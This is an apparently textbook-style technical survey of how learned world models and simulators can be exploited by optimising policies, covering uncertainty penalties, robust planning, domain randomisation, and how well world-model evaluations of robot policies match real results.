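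How much foresight a better model allows also depends on how the user sets the tolerance. One step's reward is about 9% of the largest possible value at a horizon of 11, but only 3% at a horizon of 33, so keeping ε = 1 makes the standard stricter as the horizon grows. If the user instead tolerates reversals of up to 10% of the largest possible value, the same formula gives much longer safe horizons for accurate models:

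| Largest transition error δ | Safe horizon, ε = 1 | Safe horizon, ε = 10% of the largest value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 33 | 112 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 1,112 |

With DreamerV3's effective horizon of 333 steps, the error could be at most about 1 in 110,000 by the first standard and 1 in 3,000 by the second.

Like the simulation lemma, the formula depends on the model's largest error anywhere, including its errors on actions nobody has tried. The small fishery's model fits every record, but it predicts a full recovery after a catch of 80 tonnes, when the real stock is certain to collapse. Its δ is therefore 1, the worst possible, and its safe horizon for ε = 1 is two years, but the managers could not have worked out either number from their data.

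### Planning less far ahead when data are scarce

The safe horizon agrees with an older result about models estimated from limited data. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes two discount factors. The evaluation discount factor is fixed by the problem and determines how much later rewards count. The planner can use a smaller one when it searches for a policy. With a perfect model, this would only save computing time, but with an estimated model it can lead to a better policy.

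The reason is overfitting. Jiang and colleagues counted the policies that could be optimal under some transition model, with the rewards held fixed. At a planning discount factor of zero, only one policy qualifies (barring ties), the one that takes the highest immediate reward in every state. The number never falls as the discount factor rises. In a problem with ten states and two actions, it eventually reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 deterministic policies, provided that some states offer better rewards than others. With more candidate policies, a chance error in the data is more likely to make a bad one look best.

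If the planner has n observations of every action in every state, its loss compared with the best policy is, with probability at least 1 − p, no more than

R_max·(H_eval − H_plan) + 2R_max·H_plan²·√(ln(2·|S|·|A|·|Π|/p) / 2n)

Here R_max is the largest reward, H_eval and H_plan are the two effective horizons, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π| is the number of candidate policies just described. The first term is the loss from ignoring later rewards, and it shrinks as the planner looks further ahead. The second is the loss from relying on a model built from limited data, and it grows with at least the square of the planning horizon. The best planning horizon is usually intermediate and lengthens as data accumulate. Ignoring the slow growth of the logarithm, a hundred times as much data allows a planning horizon about three times as long with no increase in the second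 term. The safe horizon for ε = 1 grows at the same rate, because a hundred times as much data cuts the typical sampling error tenfold.

Jiang and colleagues checked the prediction on 1,000 randomly generated problems with ten states, two actions and an evaluation discount factor of 0.99. The planner learned from between 5 and 50 short recorded runs. On average, the best planning discount factor rose with the amount of data but stayed far below 0.99. These problems probably favour short-sighted planning, though, because their random transitions soon erase the effects of any one action.

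The same pattern appeared in a simulated rock-sampling task, where the planner had the correct model but could simulate only a limited number of runs. The planner always earned the most at an intermediate search depth, and the best depth increased as the number of runs rose from 5,000 to 100,000. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also reports that intermediate discount factors work best. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) extends the theory to account more fully for a problem's structure and for agents that see only part of the state.

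Jiang and colleagues chose the planning discount factor by splitting the recorded data into three parts, planning with a model built from two of them, and evaluating the resulting policy in a model built from the third. This method did nearly as well as the best fixed discount factor at every amount of data. But the result assumes that the records cover the actions that matter, and the fishery's records contain no year with a catch of 80 tonnes. In the fishery's model, the best plan at any discount factor is to catch all 100 tonnes every year, so lowering the discount factor would not save the stock.

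Short-sighted planning can also cause the harm that a long-run evaluation is supposed to detect. Even with a perfect model of the fishery, including the 30-tonne threshold, a planner with a discount factor below 0.3 would catch all the fish in the first season, because 100 tonnes now would be worth more to it than 70 tonnes a year forever.

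## Methods that make simulators harder to exploit

Instead of shortening the planning horizon, developers can try to make the simulator harder to exploit. Some methods lower the score wherever the model may be wrong, some prepare the policy for many different models, and others give the model new kinds of data so that it makes fewer mistakes a policy could exploit. These methods matter most for training because, as *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out, a learned simulator can be useful for ranking policies and still be unsafe to optimise against.

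### Deducting points for uncertainty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, developed an uncertainty penalty for agents that learn only from recorded data and cannot try anything in the real environment. Their method uses the short rollouts of MBPO but changes the reward r to

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ·u(s, a)

Here u estimates how wrong the model may be about action a in state s, and λ sets the price of that uncertainty.

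The deduction is meant to make the imagined score a lower bound on the real one. At each step of a rollout, the model may predict a next state worth more than the one that would really follow. The error in the policy's total score is the discounted sum of these overstatements. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, no state can be worth more than R_max/(1−γ), so a single overstatement cannot exceed that value times the share of probability the model misplaces. If u is never smaller than the misplaced share, deducting λ = γR_max/(1−γ) per unit of u covers every possible overstatement.

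Even a small possible model error leads to a large deduction. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 per step, λ is 99. If the model might misplace 1% of the probability, the deduction is 0.99, nearly the maximum reward for a step. Yu and colleagues let the user choose λ, because their u is only an estimate and may be too high or too low. But trying several values in the real environment would use up the trials that the method is supposed to save.

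Their u comes from an ensemble, a group of models trained separately on the same data. Each model predicts a range of possible next states, and in the original program u is the widest spread that any one model predicts. This can penalise randomness that a model has predicted correctly. For example, a ball that may bounce left or right off a post has a wide spread even if the model has the odds exactly right. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that other researchers later tried measures based on the ensemble as a whole. Later descriptions such as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) say that methods of this kind typically penalise disagreement between the models, which the original program did not do.

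Yu and colleagues tested the penalty on 12 sets of recordings from simulated running and hopping robots, with a physics engine as the real environment. The method scored higher with the penalty than without it on 11 sets, and on six sets it scored highest of the six methods compared. The policy could also learn behavior that was not in the recordings if that earned more reward. From recordings of a simulated cheetah that was rewarded for running, it learned to jump and earned 4,017 points under a new reward for jumping. The best recorded run would have earned 1,809.

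The penalty hurt performance on only one dataset, recordings of a one-legged hopper, half of which came from a fully trained policy. On a scale where 100 is expert performance, the method scored 56.0 without the penalty and 23.7 with it, while a policy that copied the recorded actions scored 111.9. Too much caution cannot fully explain the low score, because a policy that always followed the expert's behaviour would have done well. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) reports more generally that MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when the data contain it.

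The small fishery shows why the strength of the penalty is hard to choose. Its records contain no year in which the fleet left less than 50 tonnes in the water, so suppose the managers deduct λ points for every tonne below 50. If λ is less than 1, each extra tonne caught still adds to the score, and the highest-scoring plan is to catch all 100. If λ is more than 1, the highest-scoring plan is to catch 50. No value of λ leads the planner to choose 70, the best sustainable catch. A penalty that rose more steeply further from the data could make 70 the highest-scoring catch, but only by luck.

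### Ending the run in unfamiliar territory

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a sharp boundary instead of a gradual deduction from the reward. A detector labels every combination of state and action as known or unknown. A combination counts as known only if the model's probabilities for the next state are guaranteed to differ from the true ones by no more than a set amount. If the policy reaches an unknown combination, the rollout moves to an extra state called HALT, which it can never leave and where every step brings a large negative reward. The policy trains in this altered model as usual.

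Real detectors cannot give that guarantee. According to *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the practical version of MOReL compares the predictions of every pair of models in an ensemble and labels an action unknown if the largest difference exceeds a threshold. With this approach, Kidambi and colleagues got the best results in 12 of 20 benchmark settings, compared with five for the strongest earlier method. Yu and colleagues argue that their gradual penalty is better in principle because it lets the policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states.

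The theory behind MOReL shows what the caution costs. With enough data and a perfect planner, the loss compared with the best policy is at most

2R_max/(1−γ) · E[γ^T]

where T is the number of steps before the best policy first needs an unknown action. With γ = 0.99, a best policy that stays in known territory for 500 steps limits the loss to 1.3% of the largest possible value. If it has to leave after 100 steps, the limit is 73%. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that no method restricted to the same records can guarantee much better, so a cleverer algorithm would not remove this cost.

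Both methods have a more dangerous weakness when they rely on an ensemble. Suppose the managers train five models on the records of the cautious fleet. In every record the stock returns to 100 tonnes, so all five may learn that it always does. Their predictions for a catch of 80 would then be identical, so the measured disagreement would be zero and neither method would intervene. Disagreement reveals missing data only if the models extrapolate differently, but networks with the same design and training records often make the same mistakes outside those records. Yu and colleagues warn that without reliable estimates of uncertainty outside the data, a policy may behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations. Researchers have still applied the approach to physical robots. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025), for example, trains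 robot policies with a version of MOPO.

### Planning for the worst model in a set

Instead of asking several trained models whether they agree, people can write down every model they consider possible and choose the policy that does best in the worst of them:

π* = argmax_π min_(T∈𝒯) J_T(π)

Here 𝒯 is the set of possible transition models and J_T(π) is the value of policy π in model T. If the real environment is in the set, the policy's true value can't be lower than its lowest value across the set. A policy gains nothing by exploiting an error in one model, because another model in the set gives it a lower value.

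Suppose biologists don't know how many tonnes of fish must remain in the fishery for the stock to recover. The threshold could be 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 tonnes, and a model with any of these values fits the records. The table gives the ten-year catch in the worst of the six models and the average over all six.

| Catch each year (tonnes) | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | 500 |
| 60 | 60 | 510 |
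| 70 | 70 | 490 |
| 80 | 80 | 440 |
| 100 | 100 | 250 |

Worst-case planning chooses 50 tonnes. If new research ruled out thresholds above 30, it would correctly choose 70. But if the biologists wrongly ruled out thresholds above 10, it would choose 90 with a guaranteed return of 900, and the real stock would collapse after the first season. The guarantee is reliable only if the set includes the true model, and a narrow set may not. But a very broad set contains some disaster for almost every policy, which makes the planner as conservative as MOReL.

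Larger problems need an algorithm. In 2005 Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, showed how to adapt the standard step-by-step calculation of values:

V(s) = max_a min_T [r(s, a) + γ·Σ T(s′|s, a)·V(s′)]

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. For each action, the planner assumes the least favourable transition in the set, then picks the action that is best under that assumption. The calculation is efficient if the worst case can be chosen separately for every state and action, but choosing it this way often makes the planner more pessimistic than the evidence justifies. One hypothesis may be that small stocks recover slowly, and another that large stocks suffer from disease. The planner would prepare for both at once, even if no biologist believed both.

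### Randomising what the policy should not rely on

Training on the average of many simulators is less strict than planning for the worst case. In the table, a catch of 60 tonnes has the best average result. That catch happens to be safe, but choosing it means accepting an estimated one-in-six risk of losing the fishery in return for 2% more fish.

Robot researchers have used the averaging approach since the 1990s. In *Noise and the Reality Gap* (1995), Nick Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey evolved controllers in simulation for a small two-wheeled robot that had to avoid obstacles or find a light, then ran them on the real robot. Controllers behaved most similarly in simulation and reality when the simulator's random noise roughly matched the noise measured on the robot. With too little noise, controllers could depend on details that the real robot did not reproduce, and with too much,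 evolution could produce controllers that needed the extra noise to work. Ha and Schmidhuber found the same trade-off in Doom, where an intermediate temperature gave the best scores in the actual game.

Jakobi later turned this into a general recipe. The designer lists the few features of the real world that the behaviour needs and models those with some variation. Everything else in the simulator changes randomly between runs. Suppose the wheels of a simulated robot always slip by exactly 3%. A controller can then work out its position by counting wheel turns, but it will get lost on a real floor. If the slip is different in every run, counting turns gives a different error each time, and a controller that looks for the walls will score better on average. As long as the slip varies unpredictably, the simulator doesn't have to model it accurately.

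This approach is now called domain randomisation. OpenAI's *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) used it to train a robot hand to turn a block to a series of requested positions. The simulator varied features such as friction, the masses of objects and the strength of the motors. Over ten trials on the real hand, the trained policy reached a median of 13 positions in a row before it failed. A policy trained without randomisation had a median of zero. But training with randomisation took about 100 years of simulated experience to reach a performance in simulation that took about three years without it.

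Randomisation protects only against errors in the parts of a simulator that designers vary. In the solar-panel simulator, several overlapping panels could absorb the same light. Changing the weather or the panels' efficiency in every run would not have helped, because the double counting would have remained in every run. Someone who knows about such an error can fix it directly.

Randomly varying the simulator also works best when the policy can find out which version it is in. A robot hand can feel that a block is slippery and adjust its grip within a second, but a fishing fleet can only discover the threshold at which a fish stock collapses by crossing it.

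### What other actions would have done

The methods so far limit the damage from a world model's errors without correcting them. Training the model on what happens after bad or unusual actions, which expert demonstrations rarely include, can also make it harder to exploit.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, measured how much this gap matters. They trained six video world models on expert demonstrations from RoboTwin, a physics simulator for two-armed robots, which served as the real environment. They then had the models predict the results of 1,750 action sequences in 50 tasks. The sequences included expert actions, slightly altered expert actions, expert actions replayed from a different starting state, actions chosen by a trained policy, and samples from everything the robot could feasibly do. RoboTwin could run each sequence from the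 same starting state, so every prediction could be checked against the correct result.

All six models did worse on non-expert actions. Their error, which combines gripper position and angle with a penalty for broken images, rose by 0.022 to 0.048 metres. Part of the increase came from videos in which the images broke down, and the rest from videos that looked normal but showed the robot moving differently from its instructions. The second kind is worse when the model is used as a judge, because nothing in the video shows that the model has evaluated the wrong action.

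Training on a broader range of actions cut the average error over all the test sequences by between 19% and 48% in five of the models. Chen and colleagues also built their own model, WorldSync, which trains on pairs of runs that start identically and differ only in the robot's actions. The training program compares the difference between the two predicted futures with the difference between the two true ones. This is a sensible target because a planner choosing between two actions needs exactly that difference.

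WorldSync had the lowest error of the models tested. Policies improved with it also succeeded more often than policies improved with an existing model, Ctrl-World, both in simulation and on four real-robot tasks. But that version of Ctrl-World was trained only on expert demonstrations, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the paired training from the effect of broader data.

Pairs like these are easy to collect in a physics simulator, which can return to the same starting state as often as necessary. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTrue*, found a way to train on alternative actions without knowing their true outcomes. They noticed that models trained mostly on successful demonstrations may show an object rising with the gripper even though the gripper missed it. A person can see that this is wrong without a recording of what would really have happened. Their method has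 four steps:

1. A program takes a recorded movement and shifts its end point, so that the gripper may miss or touch the object differently.
2. The world model generates videos of the altered movement.
3. A second network, trained on people's labels of defects in generated videos, estimates the probability that the robot, the object or their interaction looks wrong.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the world model to produce fewer defects.

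Three people then checked videos of 160 altered movements. The share with implausible interactions fell from 48.12% before this training to 6.25% after it. A competing model, GE-Sim 2.0, had implausible interactions in 7.50%, only two more videos than DreamTrue. DreamTrue also followed the commanded movements more closely.

The training also made DreamTrue's estimates of policy success more accurate. Li and colleagues took 240 action sequences from four robot policies on three RoboTwin tasks, each in an easy and a hard version, and had people decide from the generated videos whether the robot had succeeded. The predicted success rates differed from the physics simulator's results by an average of 7.08 percentage points, compared with 12.92 for a baseline world model. The baseline's errors came mostly from generating successes for policies that usually failed. DreamTrue's overall bias was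 0.42 points.

The test covered 24 combinations of task, setting and policy, with about ten runs each, so the individual success rates are rough. Li and colleagues also did not train a policy against the improved model in this test. The results therefore show that the model overestimates weak policies less, but not how accurate it would remain if a policy were optimised against it. Such a policy might still exploit errors that look plausible, such as a firm grip on an object that would really slip. Li and colleagues acknowledge that, especially when the view is blocked, their model may generate outcomes that look right but are physically wrong, and their defect detector may reward them.

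### Updating the model as the policy changes

Even broad data may miss behaviour that a policy develops during training. *WoVR* therefore retrains the world model on real runs of the changed policy, as Kieto did in the ten-hero game, but does so only once or at long intervals.

The researchers tested whether the new runs help because they come from the new policy or only because they add more data. LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, served as the real environment. The table gives average success rates over two groups of ten tasks.

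| Data used to train the world model | Success rate of the final policy |
|---|---|
| (original policy, no training in imagination) | 50.0% |
| 1,500 runs of the original policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 runs of the original policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 runs of the original policy and 1,000 of the changed one | 82.5% |

A thousand runs of the changed policy added 6.7 points, compared with 1.7 for a thousand more runs of the old policy. Before the update, success in the model could keep rising while success in LIBERO lagged behind. The two agreed better afterwards, but most of the improvement came before any update. The ten-hero game also showed that retraining alone may not prevent a collapse if the policy keeps optimising for long enough.

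*WoVR+* keeps this update scheme in its design but does not test it separately. Its main real-robot result came from a world model that stayed fixed while the policy trained. After 100 demonstrations and 120 recorded runs for each of six tasks, the policy trained inside the world model without further robot data. The average success rate rose from 39.2% to 55.8%.

Two other precautions kept the policy closer to situations the model could predict. For the first, the program explored by shifting every action in a short sequence by the same random amount, instead of adding separate noise to each action, so the robot tried new movements without jitter. On two simulated tasks, policies trained this way succeeded 92% and 94% of the time from random starting positions, compared with 74% and 86% with separate noise.

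The second precaution was for a task of about 700 steps, in which the robot packs a phone into a box. When the model simulated the whole task from the beginning, it increasingly overestimated how often the robot completed the later stages. The researchers divided the task into four stages and began imagined rollouts from recorded states at the start of each one. Success rose from 30% to 75%, compared with 55% when rollouts always began at the first stage but used the same stage-by-stage rewards. With 20 trials per policy, the gap between 75% and 55% could be partly due to chance. Like other rollouts that begin midway, these need real recordings from late in the task.

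### What each method needs from the real world

The methods differ most in what they require beyond the original data:

| Method | New runs in the real environment | What people must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty penalty or HALT state | None | A penalty strength or a threshold |
| Worst-case planning | None | A set of models that includes the truth |
| Domain randomisation | A few, to measure realistic ranges | A list of features to vary |
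| WorldSync | A small number of demonstrations | A simulator that can replay different actions from the same state |
| DreamTrue | None | Labels for tens of thousands of generated videos |
| Updating the model | 1,000 per group of tasks in WoVR | A safe way to run a partly trained policy |

The methods that need no new runs depend on what people already know. The labellers who checked DreamTrue's videos knew that objects do not float, and a biologist may know that fish stocks can collapse. Few people have comparable intuitions about what a new ranking rule will do to a social network in two years, so most could not label the network's imagined futures as plausible or defective.

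Updating the model can correct errors that nobody anticipated, but each update has to wait for the consequences to appear. A robot finishes a run in about a minute, but a platform that wanted its model to learn the two-year effects of a changed ranking policy would have to wait two years for the first update. By then, an optimiser could have changed the policy many times.

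## How well simulated scores match real results in robotics

Robot runs are short, so researchers can check a simulator's scores directly. They run a set of policies on real robots and in the simulator, from the same starting scenes where possible, and compare the success rates. Several groups have done this with video world models, and most report close agreement. The strength of this evidence depends partly on how they measured agreement.

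### Two measures of agreement

The usual measure is the Pearson correlation, r. For policies with real success rates x and simulated success rates y, it is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all the policies. It equals 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and it is near 0 if the simulated scores don't rise or fall with the real ones.

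Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) looks at the order of the policies instead. For each policy, the evaluator finds every other policy that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, and notes the largest real gap in success rate among those pairs, or zero if there are none. MMRV is the average of these numbers:

MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| · [1 if the simulator orders i and j wrongly, otherwise 0]

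Suppose a developer tests three policies:

| Policy | Real success rate | Simulated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% |
| B | 60% | 20% |
| C | 50% | 30% |

The simulator correctly ranks policy A first but wrongly ranks C above B. A is ranked correctly against both other policies, so its rank violation is 0. B and C get 0.10 each because their real success rates differ by 10 percentage points. MMRV is therefore (0 + 0.10 + 0.10)/3, or about 0.07, and the Pearson correlation is 0.79. If the simulator had swapped A and B instead, MMRV would be about 0.13, because their real success rates differ by 20 points.

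Neither measure detects a bias that all the policies share. A simulator that scored every policy 30 points below its real success rate would still have a correlation of 1 and an MMRV of 0. Someone who needs to know whether a robot will succeed 80% or 50% of the time needs another figure, such as the average gap between simulated and real success rates, which was about 7 points in the tests of DreamTrue.

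The correlation also depends on which policies the developer compares. Suppose a simulator's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the policies' real success rates have a standard deviation of 25 points, the correlation will be about 0.93. If the real success rates have a standard deviation of only 5 points, the correlation will be about 0.45, even though the simulator is just as accurate. Developers who compare successive versions of one policy will often be closer to the second case.

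### Eight policies in a video model

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Google DeepMind's video model Veo 2 could be used to evaluate robot policies. The team trained the model further on robot recordings to predict future images from the current image and a sequence of robot positions. It generates four camera views together, which helps when an object is hidden from one camera.

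The researchers compared eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. They used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and some of the instructions had typos or were in Spanish. Each simulated episode started from a real camera image and lasted eight seconds, and people marked the video as a success or a failure. The model ranked the policies accurately, and its predicted success rates were too low but had a strong linear correlation with the real ones.

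The researchers also tested scenes unlike those in the training data. They used an image-editing model to change the background with a coloured cloth, add a small or large soft toy, or add an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. They then recreated these scenes in the laboratory, and ran more than 1,600 real trials in all. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would reduce performance least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object most. The correlation was 0.86 and the MMRV 0.06, though both figures are based on only four kinds of change.

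The simulator could also compare five policies when the background changed or a toy appeared. With unfamiliar objects, all five did so badly that they were harder to tell apart. They may have done badly because they favored familiar objects. In the videos, the best policy was told to put a pink brush in a bowl but reached for a more familiar object, a banana.

The researchers also used simulation to look for behaviour that would be dangerous to provoke in reality. They generated scenes that contained a hazard and an ambiguous request. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a person's hand. It also closed a laptop when asked, without first removing a pair of scissors that could have broken the screen. The researchers rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way. The simulator can therefore find real hazards, but measuring how many it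 misses would require real trials of scenes in which the simulated robot behaved safely.

The model still has difficulty with physical contact, especially when the objects are small. In one video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

### Live policies and recorded actions

In the Veo tests, each policy chose its next actions based on the generated images. Researchers can also replay actions recorded on a real robot and check whether the model predicts the same outcome. Jain, Wu and colleagues (2026) evaluate policies this way in *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer*, on tasks such as stacking bowls and pouring coffee beans. Their world model predicts a reward along with the future states, and they report a correlation of 0.870 with real success rates.

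Replaying recorded actions is a good test of whether a model predicts what given actions will do, but it can make judging a policy look easier than it is. The recorded actions were responses to what really happened, so they can reveal the outcome. A robot arm that closes its gripper on a marker and then moves to the cup probably has the marker, while one that goes back down probably missed. A model could learn to infer success from these later movements without predicting the grasp correctly. Replay also leaves out the errors that arise when a live policy reacts to a wrong prediction.

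Replay is also limited in practice, because a developer can replay a new policy's actions only after running the policy on a real robot, and by then the real result is already known.

The largest of these studies, *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), analysed 324,000 generated rollouts from world models that more than 100 teams had entered in a public competition. Each rollout is a short segment, and a complete episode consists of 20 to 30 of them, so the total is roughly 11,000 to 16,000 episodes. In each episode, a live policy chose its actions from the generated images.

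Three people scored each episode from 0 to 3, and only episodes with the same outcome as the real run could get a 2 or a 3. Ma and colleagues then checked which automatic measures of video quality agreed with these scores. A measure of whether objects kept a consistent appearance had a correlation of 0.88 with the human scores. Background stability had a correlation of −0.45, because a model can do very well on that measure by generating a frozen scene that doesn't respond to anything the robot does.

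They also trained a vision-language model to score videos the way people do. It matched the human score exactly on 88% of more than 5,000 videos and was almost never more than one level away. Without this training, a vision-language model's ratings of physical contact were useless for this purpose, with a correlation of −0.11.

The researchers used their findings to build a world model, GigaWorld-1, and report that it beats a strong general-purpose video model by 14.9%. That figure compares averages of six video measures, such as image quality and whether the robot arm follows the right path, so it doesn't measure agreement about success. One of the six, which compares written descriptions of the generated and real videos, had a correlation of only 0.11 with the human scores. In a separate, more relevant test with live policies on four tasks, GigaWorld-1's success rates were generally closer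 to the real ones than those of the competition models.

### What a correlation of 0.99 depends on

In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) trained 18 policies on human demonstrations that varied in number and quality, so that some policies would be much better than others. They ran each policy 20 times on a real robot and 50 times in their world model. The correlation between the real and simulated scores was 0.88.

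Part of the remaining disagreement must come from chance. With 20 real trials, the measured success rate of a policy that succeeds half the time has a standard error of 11 points. If the policies' true success rates averaged 50% with a standard deviation of 25 points, even a perfect simulator would reach a correlation of only about 0.91 with these numbers of trials. PlayWorld's 0.88 may therefore be close to the best possible result in this test.

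*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used far more trials. It compared results from its world model with the leaderboard of RoboArena, a large benchmark that tests policies on real robot arms. Starting from RoboArena's camera images, the researchers ran eight live policies in the world model for 30 seconds at a time and generated 4,186 videos. This took about 100 hours on a single data-centre graphics processor. GPT-4o scored the videos from 0 to 5, and the correlation between these scores and the leaderboard was 0.989. The correlation was lower with fewer trials.

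The scoring scale also mattered. Jeon and colleagues' 0–5 scale gives partial credit for progress, even if the world model then breaks down. For instance, a robot that reaches the right object gets 3 points if the object dissolves on contact, whereas a plain success rate would count this as the policy's failure. The correlation was 0.901 with plain success rates. On the 0–5 scale, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, it was 0.944.

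Eight policies are too few to support strong conclusions about these differences. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.94 to 0.998 for a correlation of 0.989, and about 0.54 to 0.98 for a correlation of 0.901.

Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting images to show places such as a mine, a spacecraft and a nuclear facility. The policies' scores in these scenes still correlated at 0.970 with the RoboArena leaderboard. Because the leaderboard comes from RoboArena's ordinary scenes, this result shows only that the new surroundings barely changed the simulated ranking. It is unknown whether they would change the real ranking.

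### Why some models flatter policies and others underrate them

The Veo model underrated policies, while the competition models that Ma and colleagues examined often overrated them. WorldGym made both errors. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) describes its first version, which ran policies in the world model and in LIBERO, a software simulator that served as the real environment. The model underrated actions like those in its training data and overrated unfamiliar ones, but it still ranked the policies correctly.

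Simulated scores can be too high partly because the training data contain mostly successes. Yin and colleagues tested this by training one model on six hours of human demonstrations and another on six hours of robot "play". In play, a vision-language model suggests tasks and a robot policy attempts them, often clumsily, for up to eight hours without supervision. The two models were about equally accurate on recordings of successful actions. On missed grasps, the play-trained model's images differed from the real ones by about 18% less on a standard measure. The most common error of the models trained on human data was showing a success that had not happened.

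A model trained on recordings of human play gave the least accurate success rates of all the models and often produced blurred images. Yin and colleagues suggest that variety in the training data can hurt if the data doesn't resemble what policies do.

Visual errors tend to lower scores. If an object melts or vanishes when the gripper touches it, the policy cannot finish the task, and a strict judge will record a failure. This probably explains some of the underrating in the Veo tests, since Veo simulates contact poorly.

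The judge can add bias even if the world model is perfect. Quevedo and colleagues showed recordings of real robots with known outcomes to GPT-4o. It labelled 81% of the successes and 3% of the failures as successes. At these rates, a policy that succeeds half the time would score 42%.

In RoboWorld, the same judge, GPT-4o, scored about 100 videos roughly one point higher on average than people did, and it sometimes reported a task as complete when the scene had hardly changed. The procedure may make this worse, because GPT-4o scores the two halves of each video separately and the program keeps the higher score, so one score that is too high is enough to raise the result.

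Random errors can also produce both biases at once. Suppose a simulator gets the outcome of 10% of trials wrong, whatever the policy. A policy that really succeeds 90% of the time will score 82%, because most of the errors turn successes into failures. One that succeeds 10% of the time will score 18%. The good policy looks worse than it is and the bad one looks better, but their order stays the same. This may explain part of WorldGym's pattern, if policies do best in situations close to the training data.

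Overrating a bad policy is riskier than underrating a good one, because a developer may put the bad policy on a real robot. Underrating a good policy may mean the developer has to run some extra real trials.

### Correcting simulated scores with real trials

Developers who can run a few real trials can correct much of this bias with SureSim, which adjusts simulated success rates by the average difference between paired real and simulated trials. The number of real trials this saves depends on how often the paired outcomes match.

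Let Y be the real outcome of a trial and S the simulated outcome, each either 1 or 0. With n paired trials and N additional simulated ones, the variance of the corrected success rate is

Var(Y − S)/n + Var(S)/N

With enough simulated trials, the second term becomes negligible and only the first matters. Suppose a policy succeeds 50% of the time in reality and 40% in simulation, and the developer runs 50 paired trials:

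| Share of trials with different outcomes | Standard error after correction | Real trials needed for the same precision without a simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.2 points | 139 |
| 20% | 6.2 points | 66 |
| 26% | 7.1 points | 50 |
| 40% | 8.8 points | 32 |

If simulated and real outcomes differ in only 10% of trials, adding the simulator makes 50 real trials as informative as almost 150 without it. If they differ in 26%, the simulator adds nothing, and above that the correction adds more noise than the simulated trials remove. Developers can avoid this by giving the simulated results less weight.

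Simulated and real success rates can correlate highly across policies even when individual trials don't match. A simulator could predict correctly that a policy succeeds half the time but be no better than chance at predicting which trials succeed. Simulated and real outcomes would then differ in half of all trials, and the simulator would not reduce the number of real trials needed. Developers therefore need to look at paired results, like those from the 80 combinations of scene and instruction in the Veo study, before deciding how many real trials to run.

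They also need paired trials for each policy, because the bias can differ between policies. A simulator like WorldGym's first version scores familiar policies too low and unfamiliar ones too high. A correction measured on a familiar policy would raise the score, which would increase the error for an unfamiliar policy.

### Short tasks and untrained-against policies

These comparisons covered few policies, and some were closely related. The eight in the Veo study were versions of a single model, and Bardhan and colleagues compared only three policies in their tests of Persistent Robot World Models. Even if simulated scores match real results well for such policies, they may not for one with a very different design.

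The episodes were also short. Choromanski and colleagues describe generating consistent video from several cameras for a minute or more as an unsolved technical problem. Ma and colleagues measured how generated images drift from real ones over 40 seconds. Even when they gave a model a memory of earlier images, a standard measure of the difference was three times as large in the last eight seconds as in the first eight. None of the tests covers a consequence that appears after the episode ends, such as a shelf that collapses a week after a robot overloads it.

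The reported correlations also come mainly from policies not trained to score well in the simulator being tested. Yin and colleagues tried such training in a separate experiment. They took a policy that had learned from fewer than ten demonstrations and trained it further inside their world model, and its real success rate rose by up to 65%. When they used a world model trained on demonstrations instead, the improvement was smaller and training became unstable. The policy began to exploit failures that the model had not recognised, and the researchers needed new real trials to discover that its real success rate had fallen.

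## Why accurate prediction does not make a trustworthy simulator

Comparing simulated scores with real results requires real trials, so developers usually start with an easier check. They measure how closely the model predicts recorded runs it did not train on, often only one step ahead. They then use the prediction error to choose between models and to decide when to stop training. But a model can improve on this test and still lead to worse decisions.

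### Objective mismatch

*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named the mismatch between how a world model is trained and how it is used. Maximum likelihood training aims only at accurate predictions, but a planner then uses the model to find actions with high reward. The researchers compared 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 models of a running cheetah, using simulated tasks as the real environment. Better predictions tended to go with higher reward when the models were tested on recordings of expert runs, but there was no clear trend on data spread across all possible states.

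They also damaged a model on purpose without making its predictions look worse. With the original model, the planner earned 176 points on the cart task. A program then adjusted the model's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward, with a large penalty if predictions on held-out data got worse. The reward fell to 98, while the predictions became slightly better.

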